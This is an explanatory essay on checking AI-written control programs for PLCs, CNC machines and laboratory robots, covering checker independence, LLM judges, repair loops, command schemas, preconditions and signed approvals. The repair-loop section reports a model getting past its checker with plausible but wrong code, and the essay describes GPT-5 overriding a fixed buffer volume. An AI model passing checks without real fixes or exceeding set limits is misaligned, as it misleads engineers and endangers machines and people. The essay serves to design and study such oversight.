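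Two other teams have tested how reliable the gate's approval is. Chen and colleagues ran SemaPLC with GPT-4o on CycleBench. The gate approved 75 programs, 69 of them correct, but it did not approve another 69 correct programs. In PLCWorld, with GPT-5.5, programs that had passed SemaPLC's own checks completed the task in only 242 of 414 runs and broke a safety rule in 81. The two benchmarks differ in both tasks and models. But SemaPLC's test runs set the inputs directly, so they can include readings that the plant would never produce at that moment. A test that switched on X22 directly would have opened the gripper, so the program that waited forever would have passed.

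## How independent must the checker be of the AI?

Agents4PLC misread the input X22 both in its program and in the properties for checking it, and no checker can find a mistake that its own specification contains. An AI and its checker can share other things too, and each hides a different kind of fault:

| What the AI and the checker share | How this happens | What both can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
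| The model | The language model that wrote the program also judges it | Errors that this model does not recognise as errors |
| The specification | The AI extracts the requirement or writes the tests | A misread requirement |
| Data about the machine | Both take clamp positions or sensor behaviour from the same file | A wrong entry in that file |
| Control over the verdict | The AI reports its own results or can change the tests | Any fault |

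A checker can be only partly independent of the AI. GLLM uses ordinary software to compare toolpaths, but the language model that writes the G-code also extracts the requested path.

PLCWorld shows the same gap for machine data. Kim and colleagues ran 1,205 generated programs in two separate implementations of a PLC, with 5,570 paired runs. The two implementations gave the same result every time on whether the task succeeded and whether the program broke a safety rule. This is good evidence that neither implementation runs the programs incorrectly in a way that affects the scores. But both used the same simulated plant, so if its gripper closes faster than a real one, both could give the same wrong result. Kim and colleagues say that the test does not validate the plant model.

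SemaPLC separates the AI more strictly from the verdict than from the specification. Its gate confirms that the delivered file matches, byte for byte, the one that last compiled. However, the AI itself carries out the checklist review and chooses the test inputs and expected outputs. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the code and these tests can reflect the same misreading of the requirement.

### Two checkers with the same blind spot

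Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faulty programs. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If they always miss the same programs, together they still miss 10%.

Safety engineers have long dealt with this problem in hardware. Two pressure sensors on one pipe may both freeze on the same cold night, for example. This is a common-cause failure, which Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace through the definitions used in the nuclear, space and process industries. Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems, often estimates its effect with the beta-factor model. A fraction β of each channel's failures affects both channels at once, and the rest are independent. For two checkers that each miss a fraction q of faults:

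```
both miss = β·q + ((1 − β)·q)²

with q = 0.1 and β = 0.3:
0.3 × 0.1 + (0.7 × 0.1)² = 0.03 + 0.0049 ≈ 3.5%
```

Out of 1,000 faulty programs, about 35 would get past both checkers instead of 10. The 30% is an illustration, not a measured value for AI checkers. Hardware values are usually lower. According to exida's *the importance of considering common cause with redundant systems*, the standard IEC 61508 lists 0.5 to 5% for programmable electronics and 1 to 10% for field equipment. Those ranges describe equipment under a common stress, so they are of little use for estimating how often two programs fail because they rest on the same misreading.

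The table also shows what a third checker would add, if the shared misses affect all three:

| Share of misses in common (β) | Two checkers miss | Three checkers miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

At 30%, a third checker barely helps, because adding similar checkers cannot bring the result below β·q. Replacing one checker with a different kind would help more.

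A team can estimate the overlap by planting known faults and counting how many get past both checkers. This takes many faults, because with only 100, independent checkers would jointly miss 1 on average and checkers with a 30% overlap would miss 3.5, a difference too small to detect reliably. The estimate also covers only the kinds of fault the team thought to plant.

### Language models as judges

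The easiest way to check a control program is to have another language model compare it with the requirement. *Converting IEC 61131-3 LD into SFC Using Large Language Model* (2025) criticises earlier PLC research for relying on this method, because it treats the language model as the expert on whether generated code is correct.

Such judges both accept wrong outputs and reject correct ones. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), judges most often accepted wrong code because they overlooked a bug, such as a missing check that the description had explicitly asked for. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often reject correct code, and warns that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), models judged test cases they had written themselves, and most of their errors were calling a wrong case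 correct.

Using a judge from another company may not reduce the overlap in errors much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even across companies. A judge that shares the mistake of the model it is checking will accept it, and the judges in the study overrated models less accurate than themselves. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, where the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Neither study tested control code, where the overlap may be different.

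People who write programs separately also make the same mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which separately written versions of a program failed together significantly more often than they would have if their errors were independent. According to *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), typical causes are similar design approaches and ambiguous specifications that people read the same way. Later work by Hatton found that using several versions can still improve reliability. The beta-factor example also illustrates this, since missing 3.5% is much better than missing 10%.

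What a model has already seen also affects how well it checks code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty Python programs from five language models and had models write tests for them. A test counted as finding a fault if the faulty program failed it and a correct reference program passed. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code found about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% when the model started a new conversation and saw only the task description.

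Both rates are low partly because the researchers left out faults that were easy to expose. The comparison is still useful because only the model's view of the code changed. Tests written from the description alone found more faults, even though they often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently than tests written with the code in view. This suggests that models that saw the code tended to treat its faulty results as the expected ones. Writing more tests did not make up for this. When Claude Haiku 4.5 saw the code and had to review its own tests, it wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374 and found fewer faults. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports the same tendency in models that saw buggy code, which wrote an average of 138 tests that confirmed the bug and 104 that exposed it.

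A judge may do better if it has to commit to its own answer first. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that this cut a small model's acceptance of wrong answers to school maths problems from 72% to 1%. The method is harder to apply to control code, because two correct programs can look completely different. A judge would instead have to write down the expected outputs for each scan before reading the program.

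### What a repair loop selects

Many of the systems described so far send the checker's error messages back to the model, which then tries again. This changes what a pass means, because the model keeps producing drafts until one passes.

Suppose a task is beyond the model's ability, so every draft is wrong, and the checker misses 10% of wrong drafts. With one attempt, the chance of accepting a wrong program is 10%. If each new draft has the same chance of passing, the overall chance of accepting a wrong program rises to 19% with two attempts and 65% with ten. The checker is as accurate as before, but the loop gives it up to ten chances to make a mistake and accepts the first draft that passes.

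Telling the model why a draft failed can help it fix the program, or help it pass the check without fixing the program. A message that the motor runs while the guard is open may lead the model to fix the fault. But the message also shows what the checker tests, and the revisions end after any edit that stops the message, even if the program is still wrong. This can happen without the model intending to deceive.

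In *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications*, Bayat, Abate and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT-4o to help steer a simulated vehicle around obstacles. One agent turned a written description of the area into input for Dionysos, software that computes a controller with a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee covers only the obstacles in the input, so a wrong coordinate can still lead to a collision. A second agent, using the same language model, compared the input with the description and either approved it or explained the mismatch.

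The researchers allowed at most two rounds of this. They write that in longer loops, the first agent sometimes got past the checker with code that looked valid but was wrong. This is an observation from developing the system, and they don't report how often it happened or how long the loops were.

The test used 60 descriptions, covering 20 layouts with three wordings each. ChatGPT-4o solved 7 when it planned the route itself and 34 when it wrote input for Dionysos. Adding the checker raised the number solved to 39, and the checker blocked all but a few of the remaining 21. The rise from 34 to 39 could be partly chance, since the model's output varies from run to run. The bigger benefit is that, for most of the wrong programs, the system stopped and notified the user instead of running them.

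The main argument for feedback is that it works. For one language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Tu and colleagues broke down how SemaPLC's outputs on the 65 project tasks compared with the reference outputs, with and without its checks and repairs:

| Result of the comparison | No checks | All checks and repairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program did not build or run | 33.4% | 3.3% |
| Output missing | 41.3% | 18.2% |
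| Output wrong | 2.1% | 24.4% |
| Output correct | 23.1% | 54.1% |

The share of correct outputs more than doubled, but the system used almost four times as many tokens. Midea and KUKA report that AI assistance cut PLC development time by an average of 45% across several internal projects. This figure is self-reported, but some saving is plausible because an engineer would otherwise have to fix every compiler error by hand.

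The remaining faults also changed. Among programs that produced an output to compare, the share of wrong outputs rose from about 8% to 31%. Tu and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean the code got worse, because a program that doesn't run can't produce a wrong value. But an engineer who would notice a failed build at once may miss a wrong setpoint.

A short repair loop may provide much of the benefit. In *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026), two rounds of repair fixed more security faults than a single pass and rarely broke anything else. Most failed repairs had changed the wrong part of the code, so more rounds might not have helped.

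### Keeping some checks out of the loop

A team can use feedback and still get an unbiased final result if it holds some tests back. In CycleBench, for example, Chen and colleagues keep the tests and reference programs hidden from the systems that write the code. In a factory, engineers could use half of their test scenarios in the repair loop and save the other half for one final run.

The model should get no feedback from the final run. If the program fails, a person should look into the cause. If someone just restarts the AI and submits another program, the final check becomes part of a larger loop, and ten submissions bring back the 65% from the example above. This happens even if the check reports only "failed", because a pass-or-fail result is enough to select a program. A log of every submission would at least show how many attempts came before the pass. Once the model has seen a held-back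 test, the team needs a new one.

Held-back tests matter less when the checker never accepts a program that violates its specification. A sound model checker will not pass a program that breaks the guard rule, however many drafts it receives. Repeated drafting can then only get a bad program accepted if the specification fails to rule it out, as it might with a program that never runs the motor.

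People should therefore settle the requirements before the AI writes any code, and keep them where the AI cannot edit them. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) concludes that writing a correct specification still needs a human, and warns that people easily mistake a passing test suite for proof. People also get specifications wrong, as the faulty answer keys in the previous section show, but an engineer who knows the machine is unlikely to misread X22 in the same way as the model. An AI can still draft the properties if the engineer checks them against the machine's documentation rather than the generated program. A human reviewer also loses independence by reading only the AI's summary of its program.

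### Who checks the checker?

A model checker for PLC programs works on a translation of the ladder diagram, and that translation can be wrong. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) built K-ESBMC to find such errors in their own verifier, ESBMC-PLC. K-ESBMC is an executable formal definition of what each ladder element does. It makes its own translation of the diagram, runs it scan by scan, and records every signal.

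The two tools agreed on 10 of the 13 programs in the comparison, and all three disagreements came from how the verifier handled timers. In two versions of a traffic-light program, it let the timers' outputs take any value. It therefore raised false alarms that both directions could have a green light at once, which the real timers would never allow.

The third error was a false acceptance of the stairwell program from the previous section. The verifier skipped the light's timer and so missed the violation it had found in the test described there. A verdict can therefore depend on the version of the tool. This violation was harmless, but a verifier with the same omission could miss a timer that keeps a press running.

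Dantas and colleagues also tested how many faults the programs' own safety properties would catch. They made small changes to two programs, such as reversing a contact or removing a guard condition. Of 60 changes, 40 altered the program's behaviour, but the properties caught only 11 of those. On a second set of small programs, written so that each property observed the element under test, the properties caught 32 of 73. They caught 3 of the 6 removed guard conditions that made a difference. K-ESBMC detected every change in behaviour by definition, because the study counted a change only if it altered K-ESBMC's own record. An AI that left out a guard condition could produce the same faults, and even a perfect verifier would pass many of them because the properties don't cover them.

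The K-ESBMC verifier needs checking too. Its developers compared its timers and counters with the code OpenPLC, an open-source controller, runs for them, and found that an early version of K-ESBMC fired its timers one scan too soon. They also proved seven statements about contacts and latches but none about timers or counters, and all of K-ESBMC's errors involved timers.

For the timer false alarm, Dantas and colleagues built a minimal example and ran it through two more verification engines and OpenPLC itself. All three gave the same result as K-ESBMC, but they are not independent of it. One engine and OpenPLC both use the timer code from MATIEC, OpenPLC's compiler, which was also the reference for K-ESBMC's timers. The other engine's model assumes the same timer behaviour. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a fully independent interpretation of the PLC standard. If another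 manufacturer's PLC has timers that behave differently from MATIEC's, all four tools could be wrong about that machine in the same way. A plant that uses such a PLC would have to repeat the comparison on its own controller.

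## Can an AI be restricted to commands that are easy to check?

K-ESBMC's developers had to define the exact behaviour of every timer because a PLC program can combine timers, stored bits and conditions in any way its author likes. Engineers can avoid much of this work by having the AI fill in a fixed form or pick from a list of reviewed commands instead of writing a program. Conventional software then turns the AI's choices into movements, as in *MillBill*. For a PLC, engineers could write and verify one block that runs a motor only while its guard is closed, and let the AI set only the running time, so that it cannot put the guard instructions in the wrong order.

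### A form for moving liquid

A schema is a written definition of the fields a request must contain and the values each may take. Suppose a pipetting robot has four reservoirs of liquid and a plate with 96 small wells. The schema for a transfer might be:

```
source:       R1, R2, R3 or R4
destination:  a well on the plate, A1 to H12
volume:       a whole number of microlitres from 5 to 200
no other fields
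```

A request to move 2,000 µL from R1 to B2 fails because the volume is ten times the limit. Only 4 × 96 × 196 = 75,264 requests are valid, so developers could run every one through a simulator before the AI sends any, which would be impossible with free-form code.

Now suppose R1 holds hydrochloric acid and R2 holds bleach, and the AI sends two requests:

```
source: R1   destination: B2   volume: 100
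source: R2   destination: B2   volume: 100
```

Both pass, and together they produce chlorine, a toxic gas. The schema has no field for what a reservoir contains. A technician might have noticed the label on the bleach, and *Safe-SDL* points out that traditional laboratory safety relies on a person being there to notice and step in. With 5% bleach, 100 µL can release at most about 1.6 ml of chlorine, so the schema's volume limit also limits the harm here, though it would not if the schema allowed litres.

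### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used a form like this to connect GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes six months of experiments on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in an extract from broken-up cells instead of in living cells. The extract needs salts, sugars, amino acids and other ingredients. GPT-5 had to find the mixture that made a fluorescent test protein at the lowest cost per gram.

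GPT-5 described each 384-well plate in JSON, a text format for structured data. Pydantic, a Python library for validating data, then checked the description against Ginkgo's schema, which covered the plate's layout, its controls (reactions with known outcomes, for comparison) and the number of copies of each reaction. The library also checked that each ingredient was on the list of available reagents and that its volume was allowed.

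Buffer, DNA and cell extract took up 9 µL of each 20 µL reaction, which left 11 µL for GPT-5 to divide among the other ingredients. Ginkgo Bioworks' *Ginkgo and OpenAI Cell Free Protein Synthesis (CFPS) automation interface* includes a sample form with 17 ingredients. Their volumes add up to 11,000, which equals 11 µL if the unit is nanolitres. A comment in the sample also mentions an option to skip validation, which the AI must not be able to use.

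Ginkgo's software converted each approved form into runs of existing protocols for Catalyst, the program that controls the laboratory. In these protocols, one machine dispenses the buffer, another adds the ingredients GPT-5 chose, and others add the DNA and the extract. The plate then goes into an incubator, usually for 20 hours at 30 °C, and a reader measures the fluorescence. The published form has no fields for the order of these steps, the temperature or the robots' movements.

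| Work | Who or what did it |
| --- | --- |
| Choosing the problem, the goal and the limits | People at both companies |
| Writing the schema, the protocols and the software between them | Ginkgo staff |
| Choosing ingredients and volumes, interpreting results | GPT-5 |
| Dispensing, incubating and measuring | Robots controlled by Catalyst |
| Preparing DNA, extract and stock solutions; loading and unloading | Ginkgo staff |
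| Changing solutions that dispensed badly or formed solids | Ginkgo staff |
| Repeating the best reactions in 2 ml tubes | Ginkgo staff, by hand |

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports testing more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates over six rounds. The cheapest recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre. Smith and colleagues also give a lower count of 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates for the six rounds. The larger total may include follow-up tests.

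The $422 comes from tubes that staff tested by hand, and the $698 is a published figure, since Ginkgo did not repeat the older recipe in its own laboratory. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained internet access, data analysis tools and the preprint describing the previous record, but Ginkgo also switched to better DNA and extract at about the same time. Michael Jewett, whose group held that record, called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own, according to *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). But GPT-5 had suggested one of the main savings in the earlier preprint before seeing it, replacing expensive building blocks of RNA with cheaper forms. Everyone who wrote the Ginkgo preprint is a current or former employee of the two companies, which paid for the work.

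### Two flawed plates in 480

Smith and colleagues had GPT-5 generate twice as many designs as they needed in each round because some failed validation. They don't report how many failed, so readers can't tell how often the schema caught GPT-5's errors. They found fundamental flaws in two of the 480 plates that ran.

On one plate, GPT-5 overrode the fixed volume of buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the total exceeded 20 µL. Ginkgo then added a rule to the schema to prevent this. On the other plate, GPT-5's code converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand, so every well ended up with only glucose and ribose, and the reactions made no protein.

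A rule about required ingredients could have stopped the second plate, but such a rule is easy to make too strict. The previous record's recipe included GMP, one of the four building blocks of RNA. A rule that required GMP would have blocked the cheapest recipe in the experiment, which leaves it out because guanine and ribose can replace it.

Two flawed plates in 480 is a good record, but it measures waste rather than danger. Smaller errors might also have gone unnoticed, because each would look like another poor recipe. Smith and colleagues do not report any attempt to get a hazardous request past the schema. The ingredients were mostly salts, sugars and similar substances in 20 µL reactions, so there would probably have been no accidents even with a much weaker schema.

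The limits on what GPT-5 could request are the better argument for the system's safety. The form has no field for the DNA, so GPT-5 could not change which protein the laboratory made. It also could not order an ingredient that people had left off the list. These limits hold no matter how badly the model reasons, as long as it can act only through the form.

### Reviewed commands in PUDA

Ginkgo's form suits one kind of experiment, because people have fixed the procedure. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the AI compose the procedure too. Each instrument has a driver, the code that operates it. Engineers review the driver and decide which of its functions the AI may call. Each function does one thing, such as moving to a position, dispensing a volume or taking a measurement. The AI looks up the available commands and arranges them into a protocol.

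Before a command reaches an instrument, PUDA checks that its name exists, that it has all the required inputs, and that their types and values are allowed. Only the driver's code moves the hardware, and the AI cannot rewrite that code during a run. An AI may suggest changes to a driver between runs, but they take effect only after review and a restart. This saves reviewers time, because one review of the dispensing function covers every later protocol that uses it.

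However, the review covers each function separately, while the AI decides how to combine them. PUDA's checks would accept the acid and the bleach as two valid dispensing commands unless someone had added a rule about them. Ren and colleagues state that PUDA doesn't certify the safety of the chemistry or guarantee that every command is safe. They leave this to interlocks, laboratory procedures, human approval and range checks in the drivers. They say several laboratories have used PUDA, but they report no safety experiment and leave a simulator for trying out protocols to future work.

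### What a short list leaves out

A narrow set of commands also blocks useful actions. Canty argues in *Integrating autonomy into automated research platforms* that the strict specifications that make automation reproducible also restrict the flexibility needed to explore new areas. At Ginkgo, GPT-5 kept asking in its notes for ingredients that were not on the form's list. It suggested more than 20, and staff bought those they could find and added them to the list. Several ended up in the best recipes, including cheaper building blocks of RNA. GPT-5 could not have tested this saving with the original list.

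Some laboratories accept a weaker check to avoid this restriction. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a trapped-ion physics experiment in which a language model writes its own control scripts. A software filter enforces hardware limits, such as a cap on radio-frequency power, but does not check whether the sequence of commands makes sense.

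| System | What the AI chooses | What people fix in advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ginkgo's form | Ingredients and volumes | The procedure, the DNA and the list of ingredients |
| PUDA | Commands, their order and their inputs | The code behind each command |
| Ion-trap scripts | The control code itself | Limits that protect the hardware |

The filter may be enough where the worst likely outcome is damaged equipment, but not for a chemical reactor, where a sequence of commands can be dangerous without exceeding any hardware limit.

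A list of allowed commands can also grow until it no longer restricts the AI much. If users keep asking for missing functions, an engineer may be tempted to add one that sends any line of G-code to the machine. The schema would still check that the line was text, but the AI would again be writing free-form programs. It is better to have a person decide on each request for a new command, as Ginkgo did with requests for ingredients.

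### Harmless commands in a harmful order

Developers can test all 75,264 requests in the pipetting example, but they can't test every sequence of ten requests, because there are about 6 × 10⁴⁸ of them. Even without the acid and the bleach, a sequence can go wrong because of volume. Two permitted transfers of 200 µL into a well that holds 300 µL make it overflow.

State-dependent preconditions catch many such sequences without anyone having to list them. A precondition is a rule that must hold immediately before a command runs, and the software tests it against a record of the laboratory's current state:

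```
before moving volume V from the source to the destination:
    the source holds at least V
    the destination's contents plus V fit in the destination
    nothing in the source is incompatible with
        anything in the destination
after the move:
    update the record for both containers
```

Once the record shows the acid in B2, the software blocks the bleach. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair as an example. Its system translates written laboratory rules into preconditions on commands such as pour, transfer and mix. *LabEvolver* (2026) applies the idea to a robot arm, which may not pick up a pH meter while it is holding a test tube. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) proposes testing container capacities, clearances, shaking speeds and chemical compatibility in a computer model of the laboratory before the run.

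A precondition protects only if it is written correctly. Yang and colleagues tested their system in a simulated laboratory, using rules from sources that their translation model had not seen in training. The rate of unsafe events was 39.5% when an untuned language model translated the rules and 23.8% with the full system. Only 23.1% of the full system's conditions exactly matched the ones people had written. Some of the others may have meant the same thing, but the result is a good reason to have a chemist check the conditions before the system uses them.

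In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) used state-dependent checks with a real instrument that separates and identifies the chemicals in a sample. An AI agent chose which wells of a plate to measure, within limits that a researcher had approved. The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. Three would have queued a well that was already waiting, two came while another session was using the instrument, and one came when the queue was full. A fixed form could not have caught these six requests, because each would have been valid at another time. Many of the 465 calls only read or analysed data, so 12 in 465 is not the error rate for instrument commands. Liu and colleagues stress that their checks control access to the instrument and don't assess whether an experiment is hazardous.

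The approved limits were less secure than the checks. When the researcher decided to measure every well, the interface had no option to amend an approved campaign, so the limit was raised from 20 measurements to 30 by editing the database directly. The edit was harmless, but weak control over who can change a limit on an AI's commands also weakens the limit.

Preconditions also depend on a record that can be wrong:

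| What the software needs to know | How the record can be wrong |
| --- | --- |
| The substance in each container | Someone loaded the wrong bottle |
| The volume in each container | A transfer failed, or liquid evaporated |
| What is left on the pipette tip | The record covers containers but not tips |
| Which substances react dangerously | The list lacks a pair, or a product of an earlier reaction |

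In the campaign that Liu and colleagues describe, two of the 28 wells gave no usable data, and the agent flagged both as possible failed transfers. If a transfer fails, a record of commands alone would still list the well as full, and the software would calculate every later volume from that error. Sensors can correct some of these errors during a run, for example by weighing the plate after each transfer.

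After a crash, the record may no longer match the laboratory, because the robot may have stopped halfway through a movement. The software in *La Agente Óptima* (2026) puts the robot in an error state and marks every unfinished run as failed, rather than continuing from the old record.

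## What has to be checked again at the machine?

Hours or weeks may pass between the approval of a machine program and its first run. In that time someone may edit the file, other software may convert it, and an operator may replace a tool or move a clamp.

ModuleWorks' *Real time collision avoidance on the CNC controller*, a press release from a maker of simulation software, lists several ways in which a machine can depart from its simulation. The control may interpret a command differently, or the operator may have loaded a tool of another size. Operators also move axes by hand and write short programs at the control, and no earlier simulation covers those movements. The company sells a product for this problem, but the differences are real. Each calls for its own check:

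| What can change | Example | How to check it at the machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The file | Someone edits a feed rate at the panel | Compare the file with the approved one |
| Its translation | A compiler produces code for a smaller processor | Verify the program for that processor |
| Tools and offsets | A shorter cutter replaces a worn one | Read the values from the controller |
| Fixtures | A clamp is 20 mm to one side | Touch it with a probe, or look |
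| Stock | The plate is 10 mm thicker | Probe its top surface |
| Machine settings | A different corner-smoothing mode is active | Read the settings from the controller |

### Tying an approval to one file

Software can detect a changed file with a cryptographic hash, a short number of fixed length calculated from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Changing Z-2 to Z-20 in the slot program would change its hash. The approval system stores the hash of the approved file, and software at the machine calculates the hash of the file it is about to run. If the two hashes differ, the program does not run.

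A stored hash doesn't protect a file if whoever replaces the file can also replace the hash. A digital signature solves this problem. The approval system signs the hash with a secret key, and the machine checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot create new signatures. The AI must not have access to the secret key, or to any service that signs files on request, because it could then approve its own programs.

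Neither a hash nor a signature shows that a program is safe. A signature proves only that the holder of the key signed this exact file. If the reviewer overlooked Z-20 and signed the file, the signature will still be valid, and the machine will cut ten times too deep every time it runs the program.

The signature must also cover everything the machine will run. A G-code program can call subprograms from other files and read stored variables, so a change in either can alter the movements without changing the main file's hash. For a PLC, a signature on the source code does not cover the compiled code that the controller executes. Transfer software that renumbers lines or changes line endings, by contrast, changes the hash without altering any movement. It is best to finish these conversions before approval and sign the final version.

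### Recording the state that the approval assumed

The approval should also record the conditions under which the checks passed. For the slot program, this record might say:

```
program:     SHA-256 hash of the final file
controller:  model, software version, smoothing mode
tool 1:      10 mm cutter, length 119.9 to 120.1 mm
holder:      the model used in the simulation
origin:      top corner of the plate, within 0.1 mm
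clamps:      positions used in the simulation, within 2 mm
```

Ranges work better here than exact values. A hash of the whole tool table would change and trigger a warning whenever someone remeasured a cutter and found it 0.02 mm longer, and operators would soon learn to override the warning.

Suppose the night shift replaces the 120 mm tool with a 90 mm one and correctly updates the tool table. The controller now puts the tip of the new tool in the right place, but the holder runs 30 mm lower than in the simulation and may hit a clamp. The simulation therefore no longer applies. Checking the tool table for errors would not reveal this because every entry is correct, but comparing it with the approved record would stop the run.

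Software can read tool lengths, offsets and settings from many controllers, but not the position of a clamp, which someone has to measure or check by eye. *From On-Control Programming to Collision-Free Machining* (Johann, 2026) includes a picture from the machine-tool maker Chiron in which a camera monitors the working area before machining. The comparison should happen immediately before the run, and the controller should then block changes to the tools and offsets until the run ends.

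### Verified logic on a smaller processor

A PLC program that has passed model checking can fail because the controller's arithmetic differs from the model's. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) examine this problem in *ESBMC-Arduino* for low-cost controllers built around Arduino-type boards. Their earlier verifiers treated integers as practically unlimited and let inputs take any value. But on an Arduino Uno, ordinary integers have 16 bits and cannot exceed 32,767, and analogue sensor inputs deliver only whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.

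Their main example is an alarm that should sound when a tank is at least 80% full. The program converts the sensor reading to a percentage by multiplying it by 100 and dividing by the highest possible reading. At a reading of 898, the tank is about 88% full:

```
898 × 100 = 89,800            too large for 16 bits
89,800 − 65,536 = 24,264      what the board stores
24,264 / 1,023 ≈ 23           the percentage it calculates
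```

The alarm can never sound on this board, even as the tank keeps filling, because the largest 16-bit number gives only 32%. The same program works on a 32-bit board, and using a wider type for the intermediate result fixes the fault on the Uno. A test on the real board with a nearly full tank would expose the fault at once, but the same test on an engineer's PC would probably pass.

ESBMC-Arduino models two features of the hardware: the size of its integers and the range of its inputs. Dantas and colleagues tested it on 123 programs from public collections, looking for results too large or too small for 16 bits:

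| What the check modelled | No overflow possible | Undecided | Reported unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integer size only | 32 | 37 | 54 |
| Integer size and input range | 32 | 91 | 0 |

They judged all 54 reports in the first row to be false alarms. One program, for example, subtracts 5 from an input, which overflows only if the input is close to −32,768, and no sensor on the board can produce such a value. Limiting the inputs removed the alarms, but all 54 programs became undecided rather than proven safe. A second tool, CBMC, found no overflow in them either, although it searched only a limited number of scans.

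ESBMC-Arduino found no genuine faults in the 123 programs. It caught the faults in programs that the team wrote to test it, and passed the corrected versions. Multiplying a reading of up to 1,023 by a constant can overflow only if the constant is at least 33, and such scaling was rare in the code the team surveyed. None of 341 further programs multiplied by a constant of three or more digits. Programs that process many analogue measurements may use such large constants more often.

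A wrong assumption about an input's range can also hide a fault. In the experiment, the tool treated every integer input as a sensor reading between 0 and 1,023. If one of those inputs were a setpoint of 20,000 sent over a network, the tool would never test that value and could miss a real overflow. So whoever describes the wiring has to do so accurately.

The tests do not cover other differences between the model and the board. Someone may connect an output to the wrong pin. A rule that sounds an alarm at exactly 50.0% may never fire, because half of 1,023 is 511.5 and the sensor reports only whole numbers. Dantas and colleagues plan to cover both cases. They have not yet run the verified programs on physical boards.

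### Guards made from written rules

Checks before the start cannot cover everything that happens during a run, which is why machines also need runtime monitors. LabGuard, the system from the previous section, builds them from written laboratory rules. Yang and colleagues have a language model turn each rule into a form with six fields. The rule "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations" becomes:

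```
type:        chemical incompatibility
substances:  hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite
actions:     pour, transfer, mix
condition:   the destination contains nothing incompatible
severity:    high
response:    block
```

Conventional software rejects incomplete forms and turns complete ones into monitors. During the run, the robot's controller proposes an action, and the relevant monitors allow, change or block it. The language model is not used at this stage, so a reviewer can inspect the finished rules before the robot moves.

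To train and test the translation, the team collected 203 rules from safety manuals, chemical hazard statements and experts, and expanded them to 812 examples by rewording them. They then compared the resulting monitors on 100 scripted scenarios, 70 unsafe and 30 safe:

| Source of the monitors | Unsafe scenarios caught (of 70) | Safe scenarios flagged (of 30) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7 | 1 |
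| Simple text matching | 34 | 9 |
| LabGuard | 41 | 7 |
| Rules labelled by people | 54 | 4 |

LabGuard caught 59% of the unsafe scenarios and raised a false alarm in 23% of the safe ones. Translation errors explain only some of the misses, since even the rules that people had labelled missed 16 scenarios. Those 16 needed types of monitor that LabGuard lacks, such as one that tracks a self-heating reaction. The 7 catches without any monitor suggest that the scoring credits the monitors for some scenarios that did not need them.

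In a simulated laboratory, LabGuard changed or blocked fewer than 0.5% of the robot's control steps. This figure can't be compared directly with the 23% false-alarm rate, because one scenario can contain hundreds of steps and the scripted scenarios concentrate on difficult cases.

The fall in unsafe events described in the previous section is also weaker evidence than it appears, because LabGuard's own safety layer recorded those events and could not record a hazard for which it had no rule. When the team separately scored the recorded movements from one pouring task, it found that violations had fallen from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt. Fixed limits on the robot's position, joints and speed alone reduced them to 0.9, so most of the improvement was possible without translated rules.

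### Checking a program one segment at a time

LabGuard checks single actions. *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeBot, which was built for household robots. VeBot checks as much of a program as the robot's current map allows, runs that part, and then checks the next.

The language model writes in a small command language with instructions such as "forward" and "grasp". A compiler first checks for spelling errors, missing values and commands in the wrong order, such as navigation before the mapping system has started. VeBot then tests each instruction in order against the map. A forward move needs enough free space, and a grasp needs an object within reach of the arm.

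If the program sends the robot to a place that is not yet on the map, VeBot cannot determine whether the move is safe, so it sends the robot to the nearest reachable point on the known map. The sensors extend the map from there, and the check continues. If VeBot finds that an instruction would cause a collision, it stops and returns the reason to the language model, which rewrites the rest of the program.

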